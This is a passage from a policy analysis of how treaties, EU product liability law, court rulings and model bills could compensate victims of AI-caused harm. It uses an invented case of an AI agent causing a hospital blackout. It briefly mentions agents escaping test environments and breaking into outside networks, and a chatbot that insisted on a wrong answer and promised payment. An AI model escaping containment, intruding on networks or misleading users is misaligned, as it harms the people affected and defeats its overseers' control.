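The figures overstate what either country would lose by joining, since foreign courts can already seize some of their companies' assets. They also treat each country as having a single interest. *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026), a report from a Reuters conference in New York, shows American companies disagreeing. Steve Cahillane, who runs the food company Kraft Heinz, wanted "a much heavier dose of responsibility" for those who create the models, though he was unsure who should pay for attacks.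 Google's infrastructure chief, Amin Vahdat, compared the question to whether computer makers should be liable for what people do with their machines. But Kraft Heinz has little reason to lobby for a treaty, because it can already sue American developers at home and a treaty would help it only against foreign ones.

### What governments said in 2026

The United States was the clearest in opposing global governance of AI. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly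 to the Security Council* (2026) describes China as taking the opposite position in reply.

Both American statements concern control of AI, and neither mentions compensation. An American negotiator could in principle reject a global regulator and still accept a treaty that national courts apply. A treaty with an international levy, a secretariat and an expert panel with access to developers' logs would be much harder to present as something other than a global regulator. The United States does sign voluntary texts. At a summit in New Delhi, it and China joined the 86 countries behind a statement on trustworthy AI that contained no binding commitments, as The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* reports.

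The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). No public account of the deal appears to mention compensation. A warning through the channel could help a victim's government quickly identify the attacking system, but only if the rules let the two countries share the information with that government.

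The September declaration led by Finland and Norway also doesn't mention payment (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). By late November, its signatories had grown to 32 states and the European Commission (Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). They don't yet agree on which forum should take up the idea. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a body inside the UN like the International Atomic Energy Agency, while Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, looked to the G7 and G20 (SBS News, *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*).

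These signatories do not necessarily support a liability treaty. The Commission signed the call and, a month later, defended the withdrawal of its own AI liability directive. Australia signed after the Medicare breach, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called unacceptable, though he also said there was no evidence of harm. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) describes him as trying to attract AI investment at the same time. The experts it quotes wanted faster notice of breaches, better testing and more money for Australia's AI Safety Institute. A government in that position may well value a 72-hour warning more than a right to damages, especially if asking for damages could put off investors.

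### Geneva and Barbados

Poorer countries have had a different priority, which is access to AI technology. Nearly 170 states took part in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6–7 July. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) finds no shared principles in their statements and identifies access as the only recurring theme that might produce commitments. The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their positions on human rights law, but the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights.

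A liability treaty could avoid that disagreement, since a hospital can claim for cancelled operations without relying on human rights law. It would still have to overcome an older suspicion among developing countries. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on an earlier UN agreement on digital technology, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that these countries had asked whether talk of AI safety was a way to keep the technology from them. Dwan now sees more agreement on managing risks, but compulsory insurance that made developers leave small markets would justifiably revive the suspicion.

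The Eastleigh Voice's *When AI hurts people, who’s to blame?* reports that the question of who is liable when AI causes harm "took centre stage" on the second day in Geneva. The discussion does not seem to have led any government to propose a treaty on it.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states at the Barbados summit on 23 November to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). Noroeste lists the framework's six elements, which do not include compensation: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries to put these into practice.

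The framework would not be a treaty either. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described it before the summit as a structure on which countries could build their own safety systems. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to the framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it.

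Mottley's answer is therefore an exception. She also wanted every model sold to come with an off switch, so that her government could cut it off in an emergency. Barbados makes a good sponsor for a liability proposal because it is plainly exposed to AI harm and has no frontier developer to protect, but it has almost no market power.

### What each group would probably accept

The entries in this table are all inferences from the payments above and each group's general approach to AI, not stated positions.

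| Group | Probably wants | Probably refuses |
|---|---|---|
| United States | One low cap on foreign claims; a way to claim against Chinese developers | An international levy; foreign orders to disclose logs |
| China | The same terms as the United States; limited liability for open-weight developers | Foreign inspectors; a panel that its rivals dominate |
| European Union | Compensation for most of the loss; rules close to its product liability directive | A treaty that lowers protection in EU law |
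| Middle powers | Fast notice of incidents; caps that rise with a developer's size | Paying for disasters that larger rivals cause |
| States that only use AI | Payment without a foreign lawsuit; small contributions | Security rules that drive developers away |

France would have interests on both sides. President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that France intends to compete to build frontier models, and also that countries must be able to audit them. A French negotiator would want strict liability for American developers and lenient treatment for Mistral, the leading French developer. A liability cap based on revenue would partly achieve this without naming any country, but it would also leave victims of a small company's model with less compensation.

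### Low caps in return for wide membership

The simplest bargain is to offer A a low liability cap if it joins. For a single disaster, this looks like a poor deal for victims. On nuclear terms they would collect €1.5 billion, barely more than the €1.3 billion they could collect without A and far less than the €6.3 billion they could collect if A's developer had posted security.

But a comparison based on one disaster undervalues A's membership. The developer's assets in B, C and D can be spent only once. If a second disaster happened before the developer had replaced them, there might be almost nothing left, whereas a treaty that included A would provide €1.5 billion each time. It would also cover harm from an agent that escaped from testing at a company with no business outside A, where victims would otherwise get nothing.

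C and D could accept a low cap at first if the treaty raised it automatically. A total of €1.5 billion that grew by 25 per cent a year would reach about €14 billion after ten years. A could still leave before the increases became burdensome, so the treaty should require several years' notice of withdrawal. A would surely ask for a power to block increases in exchange, and the other parties should refuse, because this power would make the low starting figure permanent.

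### Money for poorer states

Rich countries could instead win votes by financing a fund for poorer ones. Guterres has proposed a global fund to help countries build AI capacity, with about $3 billion in initial pledges. The hosts' closing statement in Barbados named no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung.

Such a fund could make liability rules more useful. High-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to Gill in Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi“*. A hospital in a country without such a team may lose the logs it needs before anyone copies them. Money for investigators would help the hospital prove a claim.

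Producers might also offer the money as a substitute for liability. In the illustration, states that only use AI receive €200 million a year in damages. If a euro and a dollar were worth roughly the same, a single payment of $3 billion would equal 15 years of those damages, and it would arrive before any disaster. A finance minister with urgent needs could reasonably accept it. But the money would be spent on training and computers, leaving none for the hospital when a large disaster came. Poorer countries should therefore keep their request for this money separate from their request for liability.

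They could also ask to be exempt from paying into the treaty's public fund, which would cost the others very little. In the earlier example, D owed €10.5 million of a €300 million layer.

### A club of exposed states

Countries that expect to be victims could go ahead without the main producers, but illustrative figures suggest they would receive far less in damages. If the EU, the middle powers and the states that only use AI formed a club, its members would exchange only about €56 million a year in damages. If the United States and China also joined, the same three groups would receive €523 million.

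| Group | Balance if everyone joins | Balance in a club without the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | +€110 million | −€19.5 million |
| Middle powers | +€90 million | −€10.5 million |
| States that only use AI | +€200 million | +€30 million |

The EU and the middle powers become net payers, because their own developers still owe damages while the companies that cause most of the harm do not. Their governments would have little reason to start such a club unless it also required outside developers to provide financial security for access to their joint market. Macron went some way towards this in a message to the Barbados summit, where he argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before entering markets, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. But those principles concern AI security, and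 a leader who supports a safety condition might not support a financial one.

A club would also be useful, even if little money moves at first, because its members could settle the definitions, the rules of proof and the duty to enforce judgments while debate is still fairly calm. After a disaster, a government in A would then only have to decide whether to join a working treaty, which is much quicker than negotiating a new one. A might refuse to accept rules it had no part in writing, but the club could reduce that risk by leaving the cap and the division of public money open until a large producer applies to join.

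### A framework first and a liability protocol later

Under the framework design that Villalobos and Maas examine, states could leave the expensive commitments to later protocols, which they could join separately. In 2024, Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, proposed a framework convention on global AI challenges.

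This is probably the easiest bargain to start, since A could sign the framework without agreeing to pay anyone. That also makes it the easiest to leave unfinished, because once governments have a treaty to show their voters, they have less reason to return and negotiate payment. The Basel liability protocol, for example, is still not in force after 27 years.

Drafters can guard against this by including duties to report incidents, keep logs and register victims' losses in the framework itself. These duties would be inexpensive, and all of them would support later liability claims. The framework could also set a date for the first draft of the protocol and let willing states conclude it without waiting for the rest.

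Guterres does not intend his proposal as a treaty, but states could use it to raise the subject of compensation. The Global Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, halfway through the year he asked for. If Barbados and a few of the September signatories wanted compensation on the agenda, they could ask there to add it as a seventh element. The United States would very likely object, but it could not easily stop other states from discussing the subject among themselves.

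### How an entry-into-force rule can create a veto

A finished treaty takes effect only when enough states have joined, and the rule for how many are enough can let one state decide whether it takes effect for the others. Article XX of the 1997 Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage required at least five states with a combined 400,000 megawatts of thermal reactor capacity. The United States ratified in 2008, but the convention took effect only in April 2015, after Japan had joined. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, whose rule counted states rather than capacity, took effect in little more than two years. The comparison is imperfect because the safety convention doesn't require states to pay for foreign accidents.

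The capacity rule had a sensible purpose, since the shared fund would have been too small to matter without large nuclear states. No single country had a formal veto, because several others with many reactors could have reached the required capacity together, but they didn't join.

Computing power is much more concentrated, so the same rule would be far more dangerous for AI. Suppose A has 70 per cent of the world's computing capacity for training frontier models, a rival producer, E, has 15 per cent, and all other states together have the remaining 15 per cent.

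| Share of capacity required | Can the treaty start without A? | Can it start without E? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | Yes |
| 25% | Only if E joins | Yes, if A joins |
| 40% | No | Yes, if A joins |
| 90% | No | No |

A state can block the treaty whenever the required share is larger than the combined share of all other states. A can therefore block it at any requirement above 30 per cent, and E at any requirement above 85 per cent. At 25 per cent, neither can block it alone, but the two can together, and rival producers could easily have a common interest in doing so.

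State A could avoid openly rejecting the treaty by signing it, praising the text and delaying ratification while it asked for a lower cap.

Drafters could instead require a fixed amount of computing capacity, as the nuclear convention did with reactor capacity. But computing capacity changes faster than reactor capacity. If the treaty set the fixed amount at 40 per cent of today's total, and the states other than A and E doubled their capacity every year, those states would reach it by themselves in about 17 months. A would then lose its veto without any negotiation, so it would ask for a percentage instead.

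They would also argue over which state to credit with computing capacity. If A's developer trains its models in a data centre in the Gulf, the capacity counts as the Gulf state's under a rule based on location and as A's under a rule based on ownership. The location rule is better for a treaty that has to start without A.

The safest solution is to split the rule for when the treaty takes effect. The duties to compensate victims and enforce judgments could begin once ten states had joined, whatever their computing power. The shared public fund, which needs large contributors, could start once members held a set share of computing capacity. In the hypothetical case, the hospital in C could then at least use the treaty against the deployer in B while A decided whether to join.

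## Using domestic product liability law against foreign developers

Victims can sue under national law while governments are still debating whether to ratify a convention. The strongest such law is the European Union's new product liability directive, which covers AI and applies to manufacturers outside the EU. In the invented case, it could get injured patients most or all of their compensation, but it would cover only a twentieth of the €20 billion loss.

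### When the EU rules apply

The European Union's 2024 directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The date was 9 December in the original text, which was corrected in May 2026. A model released earlier falls under the 1985 rules, even if it causes damage years later. That matters less for AI than for cars, because developers replace their models so often. Under the preamble, a substantial change to an AI system, through an update or continued learning, also counts as a new release.

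Member states had until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and at least four met the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from August, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its act on 27 October. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia in November, but Reed Smith gives the number and adoption date of Lithuania's act, so its list seems more reliable. In August, Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. A directive binds states rather than companies, so a patient in a state that missed the deadline would probably have to use older national law.

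### A model used online from abroad

The EU's Product Liability Directive covers a chatbot that a foreign company offers to people in the EU, even if the company keeps the model on its own servers abroad. The directive's preamble covers software that people use through a network or the cloud, and supplying a product for use in the EU in the course of business counts as putting it on the market, whether or not the product is free.

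Finding a defendant inside the EU is harder. If a foreign manufacturer has no importer or authorised representative in the EU to share its liability, the victim can sue the fulfilment service provider, a company that stores, packs or ships the goods. A distributor can also be liable if the victim asks it to name either a responsible company in the EU or its own supplier, and it fails to do so within a month.

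These rules may leave victims with nobody in the EU to claim from when a foreign developer sells access to a model through its own website. The developer places the model on the market itself, so there may be no importer or distributor, and nobody packs or ships anything. The news site EUbusiness describes the rules as ensuring that "there is always an economic operator within the EU" for victims to claim from, but that may be true only of physical goods.

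The remaining potential defendant is the developer's authorised representative in the EU. The EU's AI Act requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint one, and the definition of "authorised representative" in the Product Liability Directive seems wide enough to include it. However, the representative could be a small firm with few assets, and the directive doesn't require anyone to hold insurance.

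Victims are better off when a company in the EU has built something on the model. The deployer in B that turned the model into an agent is probably the agent's manufacturer, with the model as a component. If the model was defective, a victim could claim the full loss from either the deployer or the model's developer. A company that fine-tunes a model can also become its manufacturer. Unless product safety law sets another test, this happens if the original risk assessment did not foresee the change and the change creates or increases a danger.

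The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software. An open-weight developer might argue that the exclusion covers its model because it earns nothing from publishing it, but a court could well disagree if the developer publishes the weights to attract customers to its paid services.

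### Who can claim, and for what

The directive protects individuals even if they did not buy or use the product, so a patient whose ventilator stops during the blackout can claim, though the hospital cannot. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and data. Under the preamble, pure economic loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination is not enough by itself to support a claim.

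The rules on mixed use are stricter for data than for devices. A nurse who uses one laptop at home and at work could claim for the laptop, but not for any files on it that she uses for work. Institutions can recover some money indirectly. For example, a health insurer that has paid for a patient's treatment can take over the patient's claim where the law or a contract allows it.

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive prevents member states from capping liability for defective products. This helps victims but complicates any AI convention with a cap, because injured people in the EU could avoid the cap by suing under the directive. Nuclear treaties avoid this problem because the directive does not apply to nuclear damage covered by a convention that member states have ratified. The EU would have to add a similar exception for AI, and the European Parliament might refuse to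 replace unlimited claims with limited ones. An uncapped convention would be easier to reconcile with the directive, which leaves room for claims that do not depend on a defect.

AI developers would most want to use the defence for undiscoverable defects. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have found the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. A frontier developer could argue this about almost any surprising behaviour by an agent. However, according to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour, though a preamble carries less weight than an article.

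Member states may also remove this defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A patient injured by an agent could therefore win in Finland but lose on the same facts in Germany.

### The Hangzhou ruling

Chinese law currently seems much more favourable to developers. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and got the wrong address for a campus. The chatbot insisted that it was right, promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there and lost in January 2026, and neither side appealed.

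According to Mondaq, the court held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot act as the company's agent. It also classified generative AI as a service rather than a product, so strict product liability did not apply and the user had to show that the company was at fault. The company's duty depended on the kind of problem:

- For clearly illegal or harmful content, courts generally presume that the provider was at fault.
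- Providers must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, especially on subjects such as health and law.
- Providers do not have to guarantee accuracy, but they must take reasonable technical measures to improve it.

The user in the Hangzhou case would probably have lost under the EU directive too, because nobody was hurt and the directive's preamble does not treat information as a product. The two systems would differ more if a medical chatbot injured a patient, who would have to prove a defect in Germany but carelessness by the company under the Hangzhou approach. The Hangzhou ruling gives Chinese developers a good argument for a fault rule, although one internet court's decision about a wrong address does not settle how Chinese judges would treat an agent that shuts down a hospital.

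### American and British law

American courts are divided on whether AI is a product. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that an algorithm used to score defendants for bail hearings in New Jersey was not a product under the state's law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against Character.AI go ahead where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbot expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so an appeals court is unlikely to review that decision.

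*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) found few American cases on whether software is a product, and the most common answer seemed to be that it is not unless it is part of a physical product. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would treat AI systems as products nationwide. Whether such a law also requires a foreign developer to name an American agent matters less to victims, because naming an agent brings none of the developer's money into the country.

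Legislatures can also try to extend their laws to foreign companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states, makes frontier developers liable as manufacturers. It applies if a resident is harmed, if the model is available in the state, or if the company regularly does business there. It also cancels contract terms that send disputes to another court. If California passed the bill, a literal reading would let a patient in C sue over a model on sale in California. American judges are often reluctant to apply a state's law to injuries abroad, so they would probably read the bill more narrowly. The bill does not require developers to carry insurance or appoint a local agent.

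Britain may follow the EU in treating software and AI as products. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed this on 8 October 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and that the commission expects to finish its report late that year. Northern Ireland must adopt the EU rules anyway under the UK's agreement with the EU, although Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress there by September 2026.

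### Whether existing law is enough

The case for relying on national law is that courts already know how to deal with new dangers. Van der Merwe and his co-authors point out that American law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property, even without a special statute. In one of their examples, a company's researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. Negligence law could make the company pay even though it never released the model, an important advantage over the EU directive.

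Van der Merwe and colleagues also think judges can adapt faster than regulators in some respects, because a court can decide what care was reasonable after seeing what went wrong. But they give tort law, the law on compensation for injuries, only an "important, albeit subsidiary" role. Victims may never learn that AI was involved, they cannot collect more than a company owns, and most claims settle before a judge can clarify the law. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably prefer regulation if they had to choose. They were writing mainly about American law and American developers, whom an American victim can sue at home. A hospital in C faces all these difficulties and also has to sue a foreign defendant.

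In *Artificial intelligence and civil liability*, Soyer and Tettenborn (2023) find a gap in English law. Negligence usually depends on a person who should have noticed that something was wrong, but companies build AI to work without anyone watching. A patient might therefore get compensation for a doctor's mistake but not for the same mistake by a machine. They propose strict liability for death and injury, and a special fault-based rule for damage to dignity or reputation.

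For other losses, Soyer and Tettenborn would keep the existing law, because they do not think AI adds enough risk to justify changing it. This position is harder to defend now than it was in 2023, because AI agents have broken into outside networks in the past year. In the invented case, the hospitals and factories would have to prove negligence to recover €19 billion of the loss.

The EU directive protects any injured individual, including bystanders, so critics who say that national law leaves bystanders out are only partly right. Their criticism is stronger for businesses, public bodies and people in poorer countries. A poor country can copy the directive, but it lacks a market like the EU's, which gives developers a reason to keep representatives and assets in the EU.

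### What national law would do in the invented case

Suppose B, C and D are EU members that have adopted the directive, A has no treaty with them, and the developer released its model after the start date. As in the earlier examples, €1 billion of the loss comes from deaths and injuries, €4 billion from damaged equipment and €15 billion from pure economic loss. The directive covers only the €1 billion. It excludes pure economic loss, and it excludes the equipment damage because hospitals and power companies own the equipment.

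Victims can reach €1.3 billion, made up of the developer's assets in the three countries and the deployer's insurance. If the injured patients prove a defect and collect first, they recover their losses in full, but the directive gives them no priority. If hospitals and factories also win under national negligence law and all claimants share the money in proportion to their losses, each recovers 6.5 per cent of its losses.

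| What a treaty could provide | What EU and national law provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Liability without proof of fault | Yes, for individuals who prove a defect | Claims by hospitals, power companies and factories |
| A defendant within reach | The deployer in B and probably a representative | Any duty on either to have enough money |
| The same rules everywhere | Mostly, within the EU | Rules for other countries; a uniform defence for undiscoverable defects |
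| Access to evidence | Disclosure orders and presumptions | A duty on A's courts to help |
| Compulsory insurance | No | Money set aside before the disaster |
| A compensation fund | Member states may create one | Any duty to do so, or to share the cost |
| Enforcement of judgments | Yes, between EU members | Enforcement in A |
| Cover for models still in testing | Only under other national law, usually with proof of fault | Strict liability |

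D could fill some of these gaps itself by passing a compulsory insurance law, but not the gap in enforcement.

If D were outside the EU, its patients would be much worse off. They could sue the deployer in B, but a court there would normally apply D's law rather than the directive. If D copied the directive word for word, its patients would have much the same rights as patients in C, but they would still need B's courts to accept D's judgments or hear the claims themselves. By then, patients in C might have collected most of the money.

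## Model laws and non-binding rules

A model law is a text written for legislatures to copy. Countries outside the EU can also copy the EU's product liability directive, but it was written for courts in the EU. A model law binds no state until its legislature enacts it, and each legislature can change any part it dislikes. If two countries enacted the same text, their hospitals would have much the same rights without a treaty.

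Countries can also align their laws more loosely by agreeing on principles, such as strict liability for the most capable models, and letting each parliament write its own rules. A regional body can publish a guide for its members, as the African Union did with its AI strategy of July 2024, although the strategy proposes no liability rules. Regulators can also recognise one another's decisions while their laws stay different, so that one country accepts an insurance certificate that another has already checked. Mutual recognition saves developers paperwork, but it would help victims least of these options, because regulators can't make courts enforce foreign judgments.

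### The Internet Governance Forum paper

The Internet Governance Forum is a yearly UN meeting open to governments, companies and the public. In October 2024, volunteers in its policy network on AI circulated a draft, *Liability for Harms Across the AI Lifecycle* (Internet Governance Forum, 2024). The final version, by Friedman Levy, Pajaro Velasquez and colleagues (2024), followed in December. It calls for countries to share liability principles for two main reasons. Companies could otherwise look for a country with lenient rules, which the paper calls "forum shopping". Poorer countries, which have less money for regulating AI, could also suffer a disproportionate share of the harm.

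The first reason is weaker than it looks. Courts often apply the law of the place where the damage occurred, so a developer that moved out of A would not escape C's law. Courts in its new home might refuse to enforce C's judgments, but shared liability principles don't oblige any court to enforce them. The second reason is stronger, since a country with few AI specialists could start from agreed principles instead of drafting its own from scratch. Still, a policy brief for T20 Brasil, the think-tank network that advised the G20 in 2024, lists scarce resources, capacity gaps and worries about sovereignty as obstacles to common AI rules.

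Both versions decline to recommend a particular framework. That probably made it easier for contributors from very different legal systems to agree, but it leaves the principles too loose to produce similar laws. The draft describes two national bills that would each hold AI companies accountable:

- **Brazil (2023).** Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable, each to the extent of its part in the damage. They would owe nothing if a third party had exclusively caused it, which invites the same dispute as the word "wholly" in the oil convention.
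- **South Korea (2023).** Companies running high-risk AI would be liable to users if they had broken duties such as risk assessment. They would be excused for defects that nobody could have anticipated.

If C had the Brazilian rule and D the Korean one, the hospital in C could claim without proving fault. The hospital in D never used the agent, so it might have no claim.

The paper recommends an international task force on AI liability, a bigger role for industry standards in liability law, and training and digital infrastructure for poorer countries. It also suggests studying the "chain of responsibility" in Australian trucking law, under which each company must make sure the next one can meet safety standards. In the invented case, before selling access to an agent, the developer would have to check that the deployer in B could supervise it. The duty is sensible, but a developer that had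 checked carefully could argue that it owed no compensation.

The final version comes closer to proposing a treaty. Friedman Levy and colleagues added a section that cites the Paris Convention and the 1999 Montreal Convention on air travel as relevant models, and they now want the task force to explore an international framework for AI liability. They also call the Council of Europe's AI convention a promising starting point because of its article on remedies. That seems too generous, since the article adds little to states' existing obligations.

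At a panel on the paper in Riyadh on 17 December 2024, Anita Gurumurthy of the Indian organisation IT for Change called for liability rules covering every level of deployment, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *AI Governance We Want* (2024). No government appears to have set up the task force since. The paper carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of the UN Secretariat, so a diplomat could not present it as a UN position.

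### Two model bills for American states

The Future of Life Institute's model bills are far more specific. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) introduces the AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act (ARCH Act), dated 24 July. It would extend strict liability, which already applies to other unusually dangerous activities, to frontier AI. The second bill, the Frontier AI Product Liability Act, treats a frontier model as a product.

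| | ARCH Act | Frontier AI Product Liability Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Frontier developers that contributed to the model | Frontier developers, distributors and deployers |
| Standard | Strict liability | Liability for a defective model |
| Minimum harm | 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage | None |
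| Developer's main way out | The harm was below the minimum, or its own contribution was too remote | Another company substantially altered the model, and this caused the harm |
| Clauses making others cover the developer's liability | Void | Void |

The ARCH Act's minimum produces odd results. Suppose a medical chatbot kills its first patient in January and its hundredth in November. The first patient's family can't use the Act until November, and if the deaths stop at 99, no family can use it. The families would still have claims under other laws, which the Act leaves in place. The blackout in the invented case would easily qualify, because significant disruption of critical infrastructure is enough even without deaths.

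The Future of Life Institute exempts deployers, cloud companies, ordinary users and universities from the ARCH Act, unless they belong to the developer's corporate group. The exemption is milder than nuclear channelling because a hospital could still sue a careless deployer for negligence.

Under the product bill, a court deciding whether a model is defective considers the developer's testing and security, and whether a person could in practice have understood, directed and stopped the model. An off switch that nobody could use in time is not enough to show that the model was not defective. Developers must keep safety records for at least six years after release, and a court may draw conclusions against a developer that fails to produce them. Meeting a regulation or an industry standard does not by itself defeat a claim. Friedman Levy and colleagues give standards more weight and expect compliance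 to be "compelling evidence" of care.

A developer that blames a later alteration must prove that it could not reasonably have foreseen the change and that the change caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning and ordinary configuration don't count as alterations. If B's deployer had only given the agent the wrong permissions, the developer would probably remain liable as the manufacturer, along with the deployer. The developer could sue to recover the deployer's share.

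The rule on contracts is useful but easy to avoid. Suppose the deployer in B has promised to repay any damages that the developer owes. If C enacted either bill, C's courts would refuse to enforce that promise, but the developer could sue the deployer in A, where the promise would still be valid. The rule protects deployers only if the countries where developers are likely to sue enact it too.

### Adapting the bills for other countries

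Some of the changes are simple. The ARCH Act declares frontier AI development "an abnormally dangerous activity" under the common law, a category that countries with civil codes don't have. Those countries could delete the declaration, because the next clause creates strict liability anyway. They would also have to replace the definition of critical infrastructure, which comes from an American anti-terrorism law, and decide who should bring the public claims that the bill gives to a state's attorney general.

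The product bill is harder to adopt in other countries. The Future of Life Institute designed it to supplement a state's existing law on defective products, so a country without much of that law would gain little. According to the Internet Governance Forum paper, consumer protection is seriously lacking in some African countries. Those countries would need to enact a basic product liability law first, or use the ARCH Act instead.

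Neither bill has its own procedure for making developers hand over evidence. American claimants can manage without one because they can demand documents before trial, but claimants in many other countries can't. In its summary of the EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive, the Future of Life Institute put the difficulty of gathering and explaining evidence "at the heart of claimants' procedural rights". A version of either bill for other countries should include a disclosure rule like the directive's.

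A small country should also lower the minimums, since a disaster could ruin its hospitals without destroying $1 billion of property. Any country should correct the text before copying it. The ARCH Act's exemptions and its rule on open-weight models refer to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines. A court would probably read it as "frontier AI model", but a developer's lawyers could dispute that.

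### How the UN produced a model law on automated contracts

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has been harmonising trade law since 1966. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting covers contracts made with the help of computers, including through AI, and contracts between machines. Drafting began in 2022 (VOV World, *Vietnamese coordinated resolution on Model Law on Automated Contracting approved*), and the commission adopted the text in July 2024 (UN Information Service, 2024). The General Assembly's legal committee then approved a resolution on it, which the full assembly passed without a vote on 4 December (UN General Assembly, *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, 2024). UNCITRAL also drafted a guide that explains the provisions to legislators and judges.

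National legislatures still have to enact the text. The status table that UNCITRAL (2026) published in September doesn't yet have a column for it, so it is too early to judge its success. Older model laws have spread widely. UNCITRAL counts legislation based on or influenced by its 1996 text on electronic commerce in 88 states and 171 jurisdictions, though the larger figure counts Australia's states and territories separately. In Canada, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, a national law-reform body turned the 1996 text into a uniform act in 1999, and every province and territory except Quebec adopted a version.

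UNCITRAL's own liability treaty has done much worse. Its 1991 convention on the liability of transport terminal operators, the companies that handle and store cargo between journeys, is still not in force after 35 years.

This comparison overstates the promise of a model law on AI liability. A country that adopts modern rules on electronic contracts helps its own businesses to trade, while a liability law makes some of them compensate strangers. D has no frontier developer to protect and would lose little by copying an AI liability law, but A has as much reason to reject a model law as to reject a treaty.

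No international body appears to have AI liability on its work programme. The Hague Conference is only monitoring AI. UNCITRAL's finished text would not help the hospital in C, because the hospital had no contract that the agent could have made or broken.

### Model law or treaty

| | Model law | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Starts in each country when that country's legislation does | Usually waits for a minimum number of states |
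| Uniformity | Each legislature can change any clause | One text, apart from permitted reservations |
| Compensation fund | Each country can create its own | The parties can owe one another contributions |
| Enforcement of judgments | Only if each country's version requires it | A duty owed to every other party |
| States that stay out | Not bound | Not bound |

The lack of uniformity is a practical problem. UNCITRAL warns that countries using its model laws on procurement and cross-border insolvency have adopted their provisions to varying extents. The Future of Life Institute puts its computing threshold in brackets for legislatures to fill in. If C set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and D set it at 10²⁷, a developer whose computing fell between the two would be liable to C's hospitals but not to D's.

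The insolvency model law lets courts recognise foreign bankruptcy proceedings without a treaty, and Japan, Canada and Brazil are among the countries that have used it. An AI model law could similarly require courts to enforce judgments from any country that had enacted the same text. A later parliament could repeal that clause without breaching an international commitment, whereas a state leaving a treaty usually has to give notice.

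Suppose the model law has no cap and makes both companies in the hypothetical case liable for the full €20 billion. The developer has €1 billion outside A: €600 million in B, €300 million in C and €100 million in D.

| Who enacts the model law | Money within reach of victims |
|---|---|
| B, C and D, without a clause on foreign judgments | €400 million in C and D; the rest only through separate proceedings in B |
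| B, C and D, with that clause | €1.3 billion |
| A alone, if its courts accept foreign victims | €20 billion |

With the clause, the model law raises as much as a treaty without A would, unless the treaty also sets up a fund or requires security. The last row shows that one statute in the developer's home state could do more for foreign victims than the same law in three other countries. This makes the Future of Life Institute's focus on American states more relevant to other countries. However, A's judges could dismiss foreign victims' cases so that they have to sue at home, and its legislature could limit the law to residents.

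### Whether soft rules lead to a treaty

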